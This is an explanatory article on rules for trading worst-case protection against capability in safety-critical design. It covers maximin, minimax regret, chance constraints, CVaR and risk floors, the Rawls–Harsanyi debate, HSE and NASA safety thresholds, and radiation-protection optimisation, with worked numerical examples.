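# Worst-case protection versus maximum capability in the design of safety-critical systems

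## Rules for choosing between a safer design and a more capable one

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or cause comparable harm. Examples include aircraft controls, nuclear reactors, pacemakers and flood defences. Knight (2002), in *Safety Critical Systems*, also includes systems whose failure can cause heavy economic loss or extensive environmental damage. Knight counts some less obvious systems because of the consequences of their failure. An emergency telephone line is safety-critical because a long outage will injure or kill people, and so is the program an engineer uses to calculate the strength of a bridge.

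Designers of safety-critical systems must decide how much capability to give up for protection. An extra barrier adds cost or weight, and longer testing delays a useful product. One policy is to guarantee everyone a minimum level of protection, then improve performance only among the designs that meet it. Another is to maximise the expected total of benefits minus harms, and accept bad results for some people or in some scenarios. Economists, philosophers and engineers have expressed these and several other policies as exact rules. The rules give different answers even on very small problems, and part of the confusion arises because "worst case" has two meanings.

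### The worst scenario and the worst-off person

A scenario is one way events might turn out, such as a storm reaching land or software receiving an input that nobody tested. The worst scenario for a design is the one in which it does the most harm, which may affect everyone. The worst-off person or group is whoever bears the highest risk under the design. For example, the family living nearest a chemical plant is worst-off even if the plant never explodes. A second containment wall makes an explosion less likely, which lowers the risk for the whole town, but that family still bears the highest risk.

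The philosopher John Rawls made this distinction in writing about social justice. He held that a society should arrange its inequalities to benefit its least advantaged members. Economists called this a maximin criterion, after a rule that judges a gamble by its worst outcome. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that the equity criterion and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and gave reasons for the equity criterion that do not depend on the rule.

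Risk analysts work with a pair of measures that lies close to this distinction without quite matching it. Individual risk is the yearly probability that the hazard kills one person at a given place or in a given role. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from the Dutch technical university, gives it as a product:

individual risk = P(accident) × P(death | accident)

Societal risk is the probability of an accident that kills many people at once. Individual risk does not depend on how many people share it. In the chapter's example, a car's technical failures cause a death with probability 1 in 100,000 a year. The expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year if the maker sells 1,000 cars and 100 deaths a year if it sells 10 million. The public may well refuse to accept the higher toll, although no single driver is in more danger.

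An average death toll doesn't show whether people die one at a time or many at once. An installation that kills one person with probability 1 in 100 a year has the same expected toll as one that kills a hundred people with probability 1 in 10,000 a year. Regulators who care about the difference plot the yearly probability of accidents with N or more deaths against N and draw a limit line across the plot. With a risk-neutral line, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. Dutch authorities use a steeper line for industrial plants, under which it must be a hundred times less likely.

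### Choosing between scenarios

For example, a designer might have three options and face two possible scenarios, a mild hazard and a severe one. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of net benefit.

| Design | Payoff if mild | Payoff if severe | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −50 | −50 | 80 |
| Guarded | 70 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Stop | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

Write u(d, s) for the payoff of design d in scenario s, and p(s) for the probability of that scenario. The expected value of a design is the average of all its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the rule is to choose the design for which this average is highest:

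maximise over d: Σ p(s) · u(d, s)

If the severe hazard has probability p, the fast design is worth 100 − 150p, the guarded design 70 − 50p, and stopping 30. The fast design is therefore best when p is below 0.3, the guarded design when p is between 0.3 and 0.8, and stopping when p is above 0.8.

The choice then depends on p, which designers often do not know. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, uses the standard distinction between decisions "under risk", where the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table, and decisions "under uncertainty", where they are unknown or imprecise. Hansson argues that nearly every real design problem is of the second kind, if only because nobody can put a meaningful number on how people will behave around a new machine. For example, drivers with better brakes have been known to drive faster. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder whose analysis shows that a new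 ship is practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. On Hansson's view, a good engineer installs the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and its calculations do not account for that possibility.

Maximin needs no probabilities. It picks the option whose worst outcome is best:

maximise over d: the minimum over s of u(d, s)

The worst payoffs are −50, 20 and 30, so the designer stops. The designer would still stop if the severe hazard had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, as long as it stayed on the list of scenarios.

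Maximin is supposed to do without probabilities, but its result depends on which cases are on the list. The programmer John D. Cook gives an example in *Minimizing worst case error*. A program computes the sine of a number with a guaranteed error below 10⁻⁸, as long as the input lies in a stated range. A critic asks about inputs outside the range, and its programmer extends the guarantee. Then the critic asks about a user who types the wrong number. The only protection against that is a program that always returns 0, which is never wrong by more than 1 but is useless. A designer can leave such far-fetched cases off the list, but "far-fetched" means improbable, so choosing the list requires a judgment about probabilities.

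In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) write that classical decision theory treats every scenario as either possible or impossible and leaves the sorting to the decision maker. They propose giving each scenario a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplying its payoffs by that degree. After this change, expected value and minimax regret (defined below) keep the properties that Dominitz and Manski ask of a reasonable rule, but maximin often does not. When payoffs are positive, a low degree makes even a good payoff small, so a scenario that hardly counts as possible can become the "worst" one. A designer who wants to protect against the worst scenario therefore more or less has to draw a hard line between the scenarios that count and those that don't.

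Minimax regret measures each option against what the designer could have had. The regret of a design in a scenario is its shortfall from the best available choice in that scenario, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over d: the maximum over s of [ best payoff available in s − u(d, s) ]

If the hazard is mild, the fast design is best, with a value of 100; the guarded design falls short by 30 and stopping by 70. If the hazard is severe, stopping is best, with a value of 30; the fast design falls short by 80 and the guarded design by 10. The largest regret is therefore 80 for the fast design, 30 for the guarded design and 70 for stopping, so minimax regret selects the guarded design. Maximin selects stopping because it compares only the worst outcomes, whereas minimax regret also counts a missed opportunity as a loss.

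However, the choice under minimax regret can depend on options that the rule itself would reject. Suppose a reckless design is added, with a payoff of 160 if the hazard is mild and −200 if it is severe. Minimax regret would not select this design, whose largest regret is 230, but its presence raises the best mild payoff from 100 to 160. The guarded design's largest regret rises to 90 while the fast design's stays at 80, so the rule now picks the fast design. Neither expected value nor maximin changes its ranking of the original three. Theorists have long known that rules of this type violate the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", as *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes in giving the rule an axiomatic basis. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) models this dependence on the available options. It defines a counterpart to regret, the margin over the worst available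 option, and constructs a four-option problem in which its rule, minimax regret, maximin and maximax (the optimistic opposite of maximin) each select a different option. The dependence is a practical concern for a safety regulator because whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result by adding one that no one will build.

### Limiting the bad tail

Engineers seldom apply a strict maximin rule, which selects the design with the best worst case. Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Engineering Decisions under Risk-Averseness*, point out that the worst case is infinite for many common probability distributions, including the normal, and that it ignores everything known about a design except its most extreme outcome. Expected value has the opposite defect of giving extreme outcomes too little weight, so it makes little sense to require that the stress in a beam be tolerable on average.

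The usual answer in reliability engineering is a chance constraint, a cap on the probability of a loss larger than some threshold L:

P(loss > L) ≤ ε

Suppose the severe hazard has probability 0.1 and any negative payoff counts as a loss, so that L = 0. The fast design then fails the chance constraint at ε = 0.05 and just meets it at ε = 0.1. The second result would be the same if the severe payoff were −5,000 instead of −50, because the constraint limits how often the loss exceeds the threshold, not by how much. A chance constraint also cannot distinguish between two structures that Rockafellar and Royset compare, because both have exactly the same probability of failure under a load of 100. The strength of one is never below 98.4, so its shortfall never exceeds 1.6. The strength of the other follows a bell curve, and its shortfall has no limit.

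Conditional value at risk can. It is the mean loss in the worst α share of cases:

CVaR = E[ loss | the outcome is among the worst α share ]

This rule compares designs by their average outcome over the worst share α of cases. (Rockafellar and Royset call this average the superquantile, but their α is the share of cases left out, one minus the α used here.) At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case, so the rule moves continuously from expected value to maximin. With the probability of a severe hazard still at 0.1, half of the worst 20 per cent of cases are severe. Over those cases the fast design averages 25, the guarded one 45 and stopping 30, so the guarded design is best. The fast design is best for any α above one third, and stopping is best for any α below one eighth.

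Looking only at the worst fifth of cases is also equivalent to taking an ordinary expected value while allowing for any scenario to be up to five times as likely as estimated, as Rockafellar and Royset show with a general result. A designer who has no preference for caution but distrusts the probabilities will therefore act cautiously. This partly answers Hansson's objection about the lifeboats, but only for errors of a bounded size. It doesn't cover a scenario that the analyst left out or gave a probability of zero, because multiplying that probability still gives zero.

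### Choosing between people

So far, everyone has had the same payoff. In the next example, a town of 100,000 people has 90,000 in group 1 and 10,000 in group 2, and there are three possible designs for an installation nearby. Risk is given as yearly deaths per 100,000 people in each group, and each life is valued at €5 million.

| Design | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Deaths a year | Benefit | Net value |
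|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 | 5.9 | €100m | €70.5m |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4.4 | €90m | €68m |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | €60m | €50m |

Expected value favours A, by a small margin. Maximin on individual risk compares the worst-off group under each design (50, 8 and 2) and picks C, at a cost of more than €20 million a year in net value. The third rule is the floor constraint: a minimum of protection that every option must meet before the options are compared on anything else. In symbols, with r as the highest risk that anyone may bear:

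maximise benefit(d) subject to riskᵢ(d) ≤ r for every person i

Benefit means net value after subtracting the loss from expected deaths. If r is 10 per 100,000, design A fails because group 2 bears a risk of 50 per 100,000. B and C both pass, and the rule picks B because its net value is higher. The same rule works on scenarios. In the earlier example, requiring that no scenario bring a net loss would have ruled out the fast design and left the guarded one as the choice for any p below 0.8.

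Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes both sides of this choice in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It distinguishes an equity-based criterion, under which a risk above the limit is unacceptable "whatever the benefits", from a utility-based one that weighs the cost of each measure against the harm it prevents. HSE's framework uses both. Above an upper limit, the equity-based criterion applies and the activity must change or stop, save for exceptional reasons. Below that limit, the utility-based criterion applies. HSE's web page for the document, last updated in July 2024, still presents it as the way HSE makes decisions.

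In that lower region, HSE requires operators to make things as safe as reasonably practicable, rather than simply maximise the net total. They must keep improving safety past the minimum until the cost of a further gain would be disproportionate to it. In the town example, moving from B to C saves 2.4 lives a year, worth €12 million at the stated value, but gives up €30 million of benefit, two and a half times the gain. It is unclear whether that is disproportionate enough to excuse the operator, because HSE (2025) requires the disproportion to be "gross" and does not define the word, beyond suggesting a comparison with similar cases. On a strict reading, the operator of B might have to build C.

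### Why a floor is different from a weighting

The floor constraint is not a compromise between value and risk, although it chooses B, which falls between A and C on most of the columns. A compromise rule would take the net value in millions and subtract a penalty w for each point of risk that the worst-off group bears. With w = 1, the scores are 20.5 for A, 60 for B and 48 for C. B scores highest for any w between about 0.06 and 3, so this example can't be used to distinguish the two rules when the penalty is in that range.

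The weighted rule and the floor give different results when the stakes change. Suppose the benefit of A rises from €100 million to €150 million because the technology has become more useful. A's score rises to 70.5, and the weighted rule now selects it. The floor still excludes A, and would do so however large the benefit became. Under any weighting, a large enough benefit will outweigh the protection of group 2. A floor prevents this, which is both the reason for having one and the objection to it.

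The two rules also differ if A's benefit returns to €100 million and B's falls from €90 million to €74 million, which makes B's net value €52 million. B still beats C under the floor, but no value of w makes the weighted sum select B, because A scores highest when the penalty is below roughly 0.43 and C scores highest above that. B is still a sensible choice, since no other design beats it on both safety and net value. Engineers who optimise structures for two goals run into the same problem. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) confirms on worked examples that weighted sums can miss efficient designs that a constraint on one of the goals can reach. However, a constraint may rule out every design, as a floor of 1 per 100,000 would in the town.

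The floor constraint differs from maximin because it caps the risk to group 2 at r instead of minimizing it. Once that risk is below 10 per 100,000, reducing it further counts the same as saving an equal number of lives in group 1. Maximin has no such threshold, so it requires giving up any amount of benefit for even a slight reduction in risk to the worst-off. Rockafellar and Royset argue that a limit and an objective are equivalent, since one can find the cheapest design by looking for a design below some cost and lowering that figure until no design qualifies. This is right for a single quantity, but the floor constraint involves two, and its limit on risk is deliberately fixed at r.

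The floor therefore protects the worst-off less than maximin does, and it can also lead to more deaths in the town as a whole than choosing by expected value. In the table, moving from A to B raises the risk in group 1 from 1 to 4 per 100,000. This causes 2.7 more deaths a year in that group but prevents 4.2 in group 2, so total deaths fall. But if B exposed group 1 to a risk of 7 per 100,000, with everything else as in the table, it would cause 7.1 deaths a year, more than the 5.9 under A. Its net value would be €54.5 million, still above that of C, and the floor would still select it. The example shows only that the floor can trade additional deaths for a fairer distribution of risk. Moral philosophers disagree about whether such a trade can be worth making.

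### The number and the people

A floor constraint needs a value for r, which must come from outside the rule. In the town, any floor from 8 to just under 50 per 100,000 selects B, a floor of 50 or more allows A, and one between 2 and 8 requires C. The same problem arises in theories of justice. Rawls used the term "restricted utility" for a rule that guarantees a social minimum and then maximises average welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* lists several ways to set the minimum, including a third of the median income and the least that meets basic needs. It also records the objection that citizens will continue to disagree about the size of the minimum, with the better-off pressing to lower it.

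Expected value also requires a number from outside the rule, the value of a life. At €5 million per life it favours A, above about €6.7 million it favours B, and above €12.5 million it favours C. The floor is therefore not unusual in needing an outside number. Unlike the floor, however, a value per life always allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the expected deaths.

Regulators have mostly based r on risks that people already tolerate. HSE's upper limits on the annual risk of death are 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to a risk for the benefit of society. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and proposes a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site. TU Delft reports limits on individual risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million across various fields.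 HSE says its individual limits "rarely bite": in 1999/2000, British construction workers died at a rate of about 1 in 21,000 a year, far below the limit for workers. If every design being considered already meets the limit, the limit doesn't affect the choice, which then depends on the next rule.

The last input is a decision about whose risk counts, and small differences in how risk is calculated can undo the guarantee. The average risk across the whole town under A is 5.9 per 100,000, so A would pass a limit of 10 per 100,000 for the average resident, even though group 2's risk is 50 per 100,000. The result also depends on who is in group 2. If they live next to the site, A fails because the British limit for the public is also 10 per 100,000. If they work there, the limit is 100 per 100,000 and A passes easily.

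Regulators have partial remedies. HSE tells assessors to consider hypothetical people at greatest risk, including those outside the site boundary. Dutch policy on industrial hazards, as TU Delft describes it, assumes an unprotected person who is constantly present at a given spot. This makes individual risk a property of the place, so an operator cannot reduce it by showing that the neighbours are usually at work. HSE acknowledges that limits of this kind can push assessors towards worst-case assumptions that overestimate the risk. The two meanings of "worst case" then merge, and a rule meant to protect the worst-off person starts to work like maximin over scenarios.

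Even a floor for each group depends on where the analyst draws the groups. Design B passes with a risk of 8 in group 2, but that is an average over 10,000 people. If 1,000 of them live close to the site and bear a risk of 44 while the other 9,000 bear 4, the average is still 8, but B breaches the floor of 10 for those 1,000. The formula requires the floor to hold for every person, so it now selects C.

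## Arguments for and against putting the worst case first

The best-known defence of maximin, by John Rawls, is narrower than its reputation suggests. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) writes that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide" to choice under uncertainty, and defends it only for situations with three special features. Critics have argued ever since about whether using maximin in those situations ever leads to a different choice than using expected value.

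### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from an "original position" behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows their own class, talents or convictions. Since anyone might turn out to be the worst-off member of society, that member's life is also the worst scenario for whoever is choosing, and the two meanings of "worst case" coincide. Rawls compares the result to the society people would design if an enemy were going to assign them their places in it.

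Rawls holds that maximin is most plausible when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and could face outcomes under the other options that one could hardly accept. He argues that the original position closely fits these conditions. Choosers behind the veil of ignorance know none of the probabilities, his principles guarantee equal liberties and a satisfactory minimum, and a society that maximised welfare might take away some people's liberty for the benefit of the rest.

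Engineering decisions often fit Rawls's conditions less well. In the earlier example of the fast, guarded and stop designs, the designer may not know the odds of the severe hazard and may find a payoff of −50 unacceptable, which is a reason to reject the fast design. But the guarded design yields at least 20, which is hardly a disaster compared with the 30 that stopping guarantees, and it yields 70 if the hazard is mild. Unless the designer places almost no value on the extra 40 units, Rawls's conditions do not support stopping, although maximin selects it.

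### The flight to Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin failed even on everyday choices. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that starts the next day, so taking it means flying there. Under maximin, the New Yorker must take the New York job, because its worst outcome is a poor job while the worst outcome of the Chicago offer is death in a plane crash. This holds however unlikely the crash and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who lived by the rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

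Suppose the poor job is worth 40 to the New Yorker, the good job 100 and death −100,000. Going to Chicago then has the higher expected value as long as the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 1,700, and no one would board a plane if the risk were anywhere near that high.

Rawls's conditions exclude this case because the traveller can look up how often planes crash and cares a great deal about the difference between the two jobs. Harsanyi accepts that maximin leads to reasonable choices in some situations, but thinks it does so only when it agrees, or nearly agrees, with maximising expected utility. Expected utility is expected value with each outcome measured by how much it matters to the person. Where the two rules lead to very different choices, Harsanyi thinks maximin is always the wrong one.

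The worst-case rule and expected utility agree in a wide range of cases. Suppose a decent life is worth 100 to someone, a rich one 101 and an intolerable one −1,000. This person cares little about getting more than a decent life and dreads the bad outcome, as Rawls requires. If they can have a decent life for certain or gamble between the other two, expected utility also favors the decent life, unless the chance of the intolerable one is below about 1 in 1,100. So the rules disagree only when that chance is very small, and the hard case is a person who can't tell whether it is.

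Harsanyi answers that this person has to settle on some probability anyway. Suppose someone can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Anyone who picks the first bet is treating the chance of a win as at least one half. By the same logic, a person who follows maximin behaves as if the worst outcome were nearly certain, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that. Behind the veil of ignorance, Harsanyi would assume an equal chance of landing in each place in society. Maximising expected utility then means maximising average utility.

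However, the bet shows only that an observer can infer a probability from a choice, not that the chooser had grounds for it. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) remarks that two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers also imply probabilities, which does not mean that the dogs never face real uncertainty. He also calls it essentially arbitrary to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. Harsanyi, though, also defends equal chances on the ground that they give everyone's interests the same weight.

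According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls replied to Harsanyi that people in the original position have reason to be careful even if they are not timid, because they are fixing the conditions for all their later choices and can neither repeat nor renegotiate the decision. This applies even to someone who loves gambling, since a careless choice might leave them in a repressive society that forbids it.

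This doesn't fully answer the flight example, since death in a crash is as irrevocable as any political outcome. The cases differ more in how much the chooser stands to gain by taking the risk. Rawls seems to have moved in this direction. According to the encyclopedia, he later said that ignorance of the odds plays only a minor role in the argument, and that what matters is that the minimum is tolerable and the alternatives are not. That brings him closer to Harsanyi, because a person with those attitudes would usually also choose the safe option when maximizing expected utility.

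### Who counts as the worst-off

Harsanyi also attacks the difference principle, Rawls's rule that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. In one example, two patients have pneumonia and a doctor has enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the doctor should treat the second patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi thinks it is common sense to treat the first, who would benefit far more.

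Rawls grounds this priority in Kant's demand that people treat each other as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi finds this forced, because a doctor who withholds an antibiotic is not using the patient for anything, only refusing something the patient had no prior right to. His answer is fair for antibiotics but weaker for industrial safety. The operator of a chemical plant puts its neighbours' lives at risk, and much of the benefit goes to other people.

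Rawls replied to the counterexamples in print in 1974, before Harsanyi's paper, dated May 1973, had been published. He said that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for doctors and patients. Harsanyi added a postscript calling this defence "singularly inept". A health service also has to decide, among several hundred thousand patients, whether to give priority to those who would benefit most or to those who are most hopelessly ill. Harsanyi asks how many people it would take for one morality to give way to another.

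Rawls's definition of "least advantaged" gives him a better defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the term refers to people with the smallest share of income, wealth and positions of authority, such as unskilled workers on the minimum wage. Other principles govern help for people with severe disabilities. The cancer patient is therefore not a counterexample, but the principle also doesn't directly apply to a family living next to a chemical plant. An engineer who wants to prioritise the people at highest risk needs a separate argument.

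Such an engineer must also decide how to count benefits to people who are not the worst off. Suppose a variant of design C in the earlier town cuts the risk in group 1 from 2 to 1 per 100,000 and leaves group 2 at 2. Maximin rates the two versions equally, because the worst-off group is no safer. *Original position arguments* recounts the economist Amartya Sen's objection that the difference principle can likewise fail to count a change as an improvement even though some people gain and nobody loses. The usual fix is to break ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on.

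The timing of the comparison matters even more. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* describes an "ex-post" version of the principle, which compares people after events have played out. This version applies maximin between people, scoring each final outcome by the well-being of its worst-off member, and then takes the expected value of those scores across scenarios. In a town of 100,000, the worst-off person at the end of the year is usually someone who has died, so if survivors all do equally well, this principle favours the design most likely to kill nobody. If deaths are independent, the chance of no deaths is about 0.3 per cent for design A, 1.2 per cent for B and 13.5 per cent for C. The ranking depends on total deaths, regardless of how the risk is spread. Protecting group 2 therefore requires comparing people's risks beforehand, as limits on individual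 risk do.

According to the encyclopedia, maximin reasoning favours Rawls's principles over plain utilitarianism, which guarantees nobody anything. It does not favour them over a rival that also secures basic liberties and a social minimum, because that rival has no intolerable outcomes either. Rawls needs other arguments for going beyond the minimum to the difference principle. This matters for design because maximin by itself supports only a guaranteed minimum.

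### What groups choose in a laboratory

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer thought Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed because each was reasoning alone, from a single person's experience. Their book *Choosing Justice* (1992) describes laboratory experiments in which groups discussed principles for distributing income under conditions meant to approximate the veil of ignorance. The experiments tested whether groups could agree unanimously, whether different groups would agree on the same principle, and whether it would be Rawls's, Harsanyi's or another. In further experiments, participants lived under a principle of redistribution, to test whether they still accepted it once they had earnings to lose and whether it made them less productive. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa replicated the initial experiments in Poland.

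Most participants rejected both philosophers' principles. According to Sunstein, they preferred to maximise the average subject to a floor. He sees this as indirect support for treating precautions against risk the same way.

The experiments undermine the idea that impartial people naturally arrive at maximin, but they are only indirect evidence against maximin itself. A popular rule isn't necessarily just, although Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that agreement between impartial people is evidence about fairness. A bigger problem is that Rawls's argument depends on outcomes that nobody could accept, and no ethical experiment can expose its participants to those. People who will give up some security for a higher average income might not do so if the worst outcome were death.

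### Regulators who do not know the odds

Sunstein has tried to say when a government regulator should follow maximin. In *Maximin*, an article from 2020, Sunstein argues that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but becomes attractive under any of four conditions:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- They are highly improbable, but so bad that eliminating them may be worthwhile even in terms of expected value.
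- The regulator faces Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, and cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.
- The probability distribution may have a "fat tail", which makes very bad outcomes more likely than usual.

The first two conditions give no independent support to maximin, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already recommend the precaution. A fat tail is part of the probability distribution, so a regulator who knows its shape can include it in the calculation. Only Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, gives the regulator a reason to use a different rule.

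Sunstein thinks that pure uncertainty of this kind is rare in regulation. More often, officials can give a range for the chance of a catastrophe, such as 1 to 5 per cent. Sometimes they can decide without knowing the probabilities. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it.

For the cases that remain, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the regulator loses by ruling it out. Suppose one option yields between −5 and 10 and another between −6 and 15. Under maximin, the regulator would choose the first, but this makes sense only if the step from −5 to −6 is serious, such as the difference between life and death. Or suppose allowing a new technology could bring net benefits of up to $2 billion a year or a net loss of up to $10 million. A ban avoids the loss, but a society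 that can easily absorb $10 million should probably allow the technology. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not itself cause extremely significant losses.

These conditions are close to Rawls's, but with a looser requirement about gains. Rawls required the chooser to care very little for gains above the minimum. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied that requirement to environmental policy and argued that climate change and genetically modified crops both met it. Sunstein objects that precautions in real disputes usually involve larger losses, since a ban on modified crops, for example, could deprive very poor people of an inexpensive source of nutrition. He also finds that the example of modified crops, and the political theorist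 Jon Elster's similar example of nuclear power, now look badly out of date. Anyone who uses the rule runs the same risk, because the judgment that little would be lost is itself a forecast.

### A crew's lives and a mission's cost

NASA requires a spacecraft that carries people to meet a minimum level of safety, stated as a maximum probability of losing the crew (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014, *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*). The craft must also be as safe as reasonably practicable, even if it already exceeds that minimum. The minimum tightens over time, from a threshold for the first flights to a stricter goal for repeated missions. When designers compare alternatives, safety must weigh more than cost, schedule or technical performance.

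Checking a design against the minimum is difficult because analysts can only add up the risks of accidents they have thought of. Engineers had underestimated the interactions between components that destroyed the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Dezfuli and colleagues propose reserving part of the allowed risk for accidents of this kind. If the limit on the risk of losing the crew were 1 in 100 and experience suggested reserving half of it, the calculated risk could be at most 1 in 200. The reserve would shrink as flights provided evidence. It is a numerical counterpart to Hansson's lifeboats, with the advantage that past programmes give some idea of how large it should be.

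The duty to go beyond the minimum rests on a moral view, which Everett (2026), in *An Expected Value Approach to "As Safe as Reasonably Practicable"*, describes as the belief that life is in some sense precious beyond measure, so that trading it for money, time or prestige is to some degree an affront to human dignity. Standard decision analysis makes this trade by putting a price on the lives at risk. American health officials, for instance, use a central value of $13.4 million per life for 2026, within a range from $6.2 million to $20.3 million. Everett sees a difficulty with the moral view, which is that any mission that puts people at risk implicitly places some value on their lives, whether or not anyone states it.

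Everett's way out is to turn the calculation around. Let P be the probability that a mission succeeds, R the value of its success, C its cost and L the value of the lives on board, and assume that failure kills the crew. The expected value of the mission is

P·R − C − (1 − P)·L

An analyst would normally fill in L and compare the totals. Everett leaves L open and asks, for each system i, how high it could go before the mission stopped being worth flying. Setting the expected value to zero and solving for L gives

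L_i = (P_i·R − C_i) / (1 − P_i)

The method selects the system with the highest L_i. Suppose that R is 1,000 and three systems are available.

| System | P | C | Highest L | Expected value if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.95 | 200 | 15,000 | 700 |
| Middle | 0.99 | 400 | 59,000 | 580 |
| Expensive | 0.995 | 800 | 39,000 | 190 |

If lives are valued at 1,000, maximizing expected value leads to the cheap system, which loses the crew in 1 of 20 flights, while Everett's method leads to the middle one, which loses the crew in 1 of 100.

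Varying L shows the reason for doing so. The cheap system has the highest expected value when L is below 4,000, and the middle system has the highest when L is between 4,000 and 79,000. Above 79,000 the expensive system has the highest, but every system then has a negative expected value and nobody should fly. So the middle system is the safest one that a person could have reason to prefer while still wanting the mission to go ahead. The method's main attraction is that people who disagree about the value of a life can accept this choice without settling their disagreement.

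The method's choice depends heavily on R, the value of the mission. If R rises from 1,000 to just over 1,200, the expensive system has the highest L_i and the method selects it. If R falls below 450, it selects the cheap one. Everett acknowledges that the value of exploration is hard to estimate, since much of what NASA does is discovery, and suggests repeating the calculation over a range of values for R. The method therefore still requires a controversial price, but for the mission instead of the crew. That may be progress, because people may find it less offensive to argue about what a mission is worth.

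Someone who believed that life was precious beyond measure might still object that, under this method, a system that would halve the crew's risk is rejected to save 400. Under NASA's earlier guidance, designers would increase safety until cost, schedule or performance became intolerable, so with a budget of 800 they would choose the expensive system. Everett presents this difference as a benefit, since the calculation gives managers an objective reason to resist demands for ever more safety. The method also doesn't replace the minimum safety requirement. If NASA allowed at most a 1 in 150 chance of losing the crew, the middle system would not meet the requirement and only the expensive one could fly.

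### Small gains at any price

One objection applies to every rule that gives someone absolute priority. Rawls states it against the difference principle, saying that it seems extraordinary that a billion dollars for the better-off should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He also gives a mathematical version, in which one option pays 0 in bad circumstances and n in good ones, while the other pays 1/n in bad circumstances and 1 in good ones. Someone following maximin always chooses the second, because 1/n is more than 0. At n = 1,000, they give up a possible 1,000 to secure a thousandth, although the first option has the higher expected value whenever the chance of good circumstances exceeds about one in a million.

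Rawls answers that such choices do not arise in a just society, because equal liberties and fair opportunities restrict the possible arrangements, and the better-off can gain only in ways that also help the worst-off. Whatever its merits for income, this answer doesn't carry over to safety, where the choices arise all the time. Each successive reduction in risk tends to cost more than the one before, so an engineer who must always help the worst-off first will eventually have to spend an enormous amount for a tiny gain.

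The problem gets worse when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces several possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser disasters, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. It can prevent any of them at a high cost. Under maximin, the society would spend on the catastrophes first, and after paying to prevent even one, it might have nothing left for the disasters that are almost sure to occur.

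A minimum standard of protection gives the worst case priority only until the standard is met, but until then the priority is absolute. If the risk limit is 10 per 100,000, a design that exposes one group to a risk of 10.1 per 100,000 fails, and its builder must remove the excess whatever the cost or abandon the project. Regulators soften this rule with exceptions, such as HSE's allowance for "exceptional reasons", and so accept that some benefits are large enough to outweigh the limit.

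The duty to improve beyond the minimum can also grow without bound, and radiation protection is the clearest example. *General principles of radiation protection*, an article of the Euratom directive on radiation safety, lists three principles. Justification requires that a practice exposing people to radiation bring benefits that outweigh the harm to health. Optimisation requires operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, given technical knowledge and economic and social factors. Dose limits cap the total that any worker or member of the public may receive. Optimisation also addresses fairness. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which publishes recommendations in this field, includes restrictions on individual doses in its *Principle of optimisation* (2019) so that a low total does not hide a high dose to a few people.

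The word "reasonably" is supposed to limit spending. Suppose a nuclear plant can halve its workers' remaining dose repeatedly, for €1 million each time. The first million might remove 8 units of dose, the next 4, then 2, then 1. The price per unit doubles at every step, yet each step looks much like the one before. Without a maximum price, a regulator will find it hard to say where the plant may stop.

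Everett, who works at the Idaho National Laboratory, an American research centre, reports that by early 2026 both the laboratory and a British review of nuclear regulation had criticised how regulators apply this duty and the closely related British duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. They argued that the demand for "relevant good practice" has become too prescriptive and pushes operators into measures far beyond what is reasonable, wasting effort and reducing innovation. Everett makes a milder recommendation, that designers should have to consider the best available technology but not necessarily adopt it.

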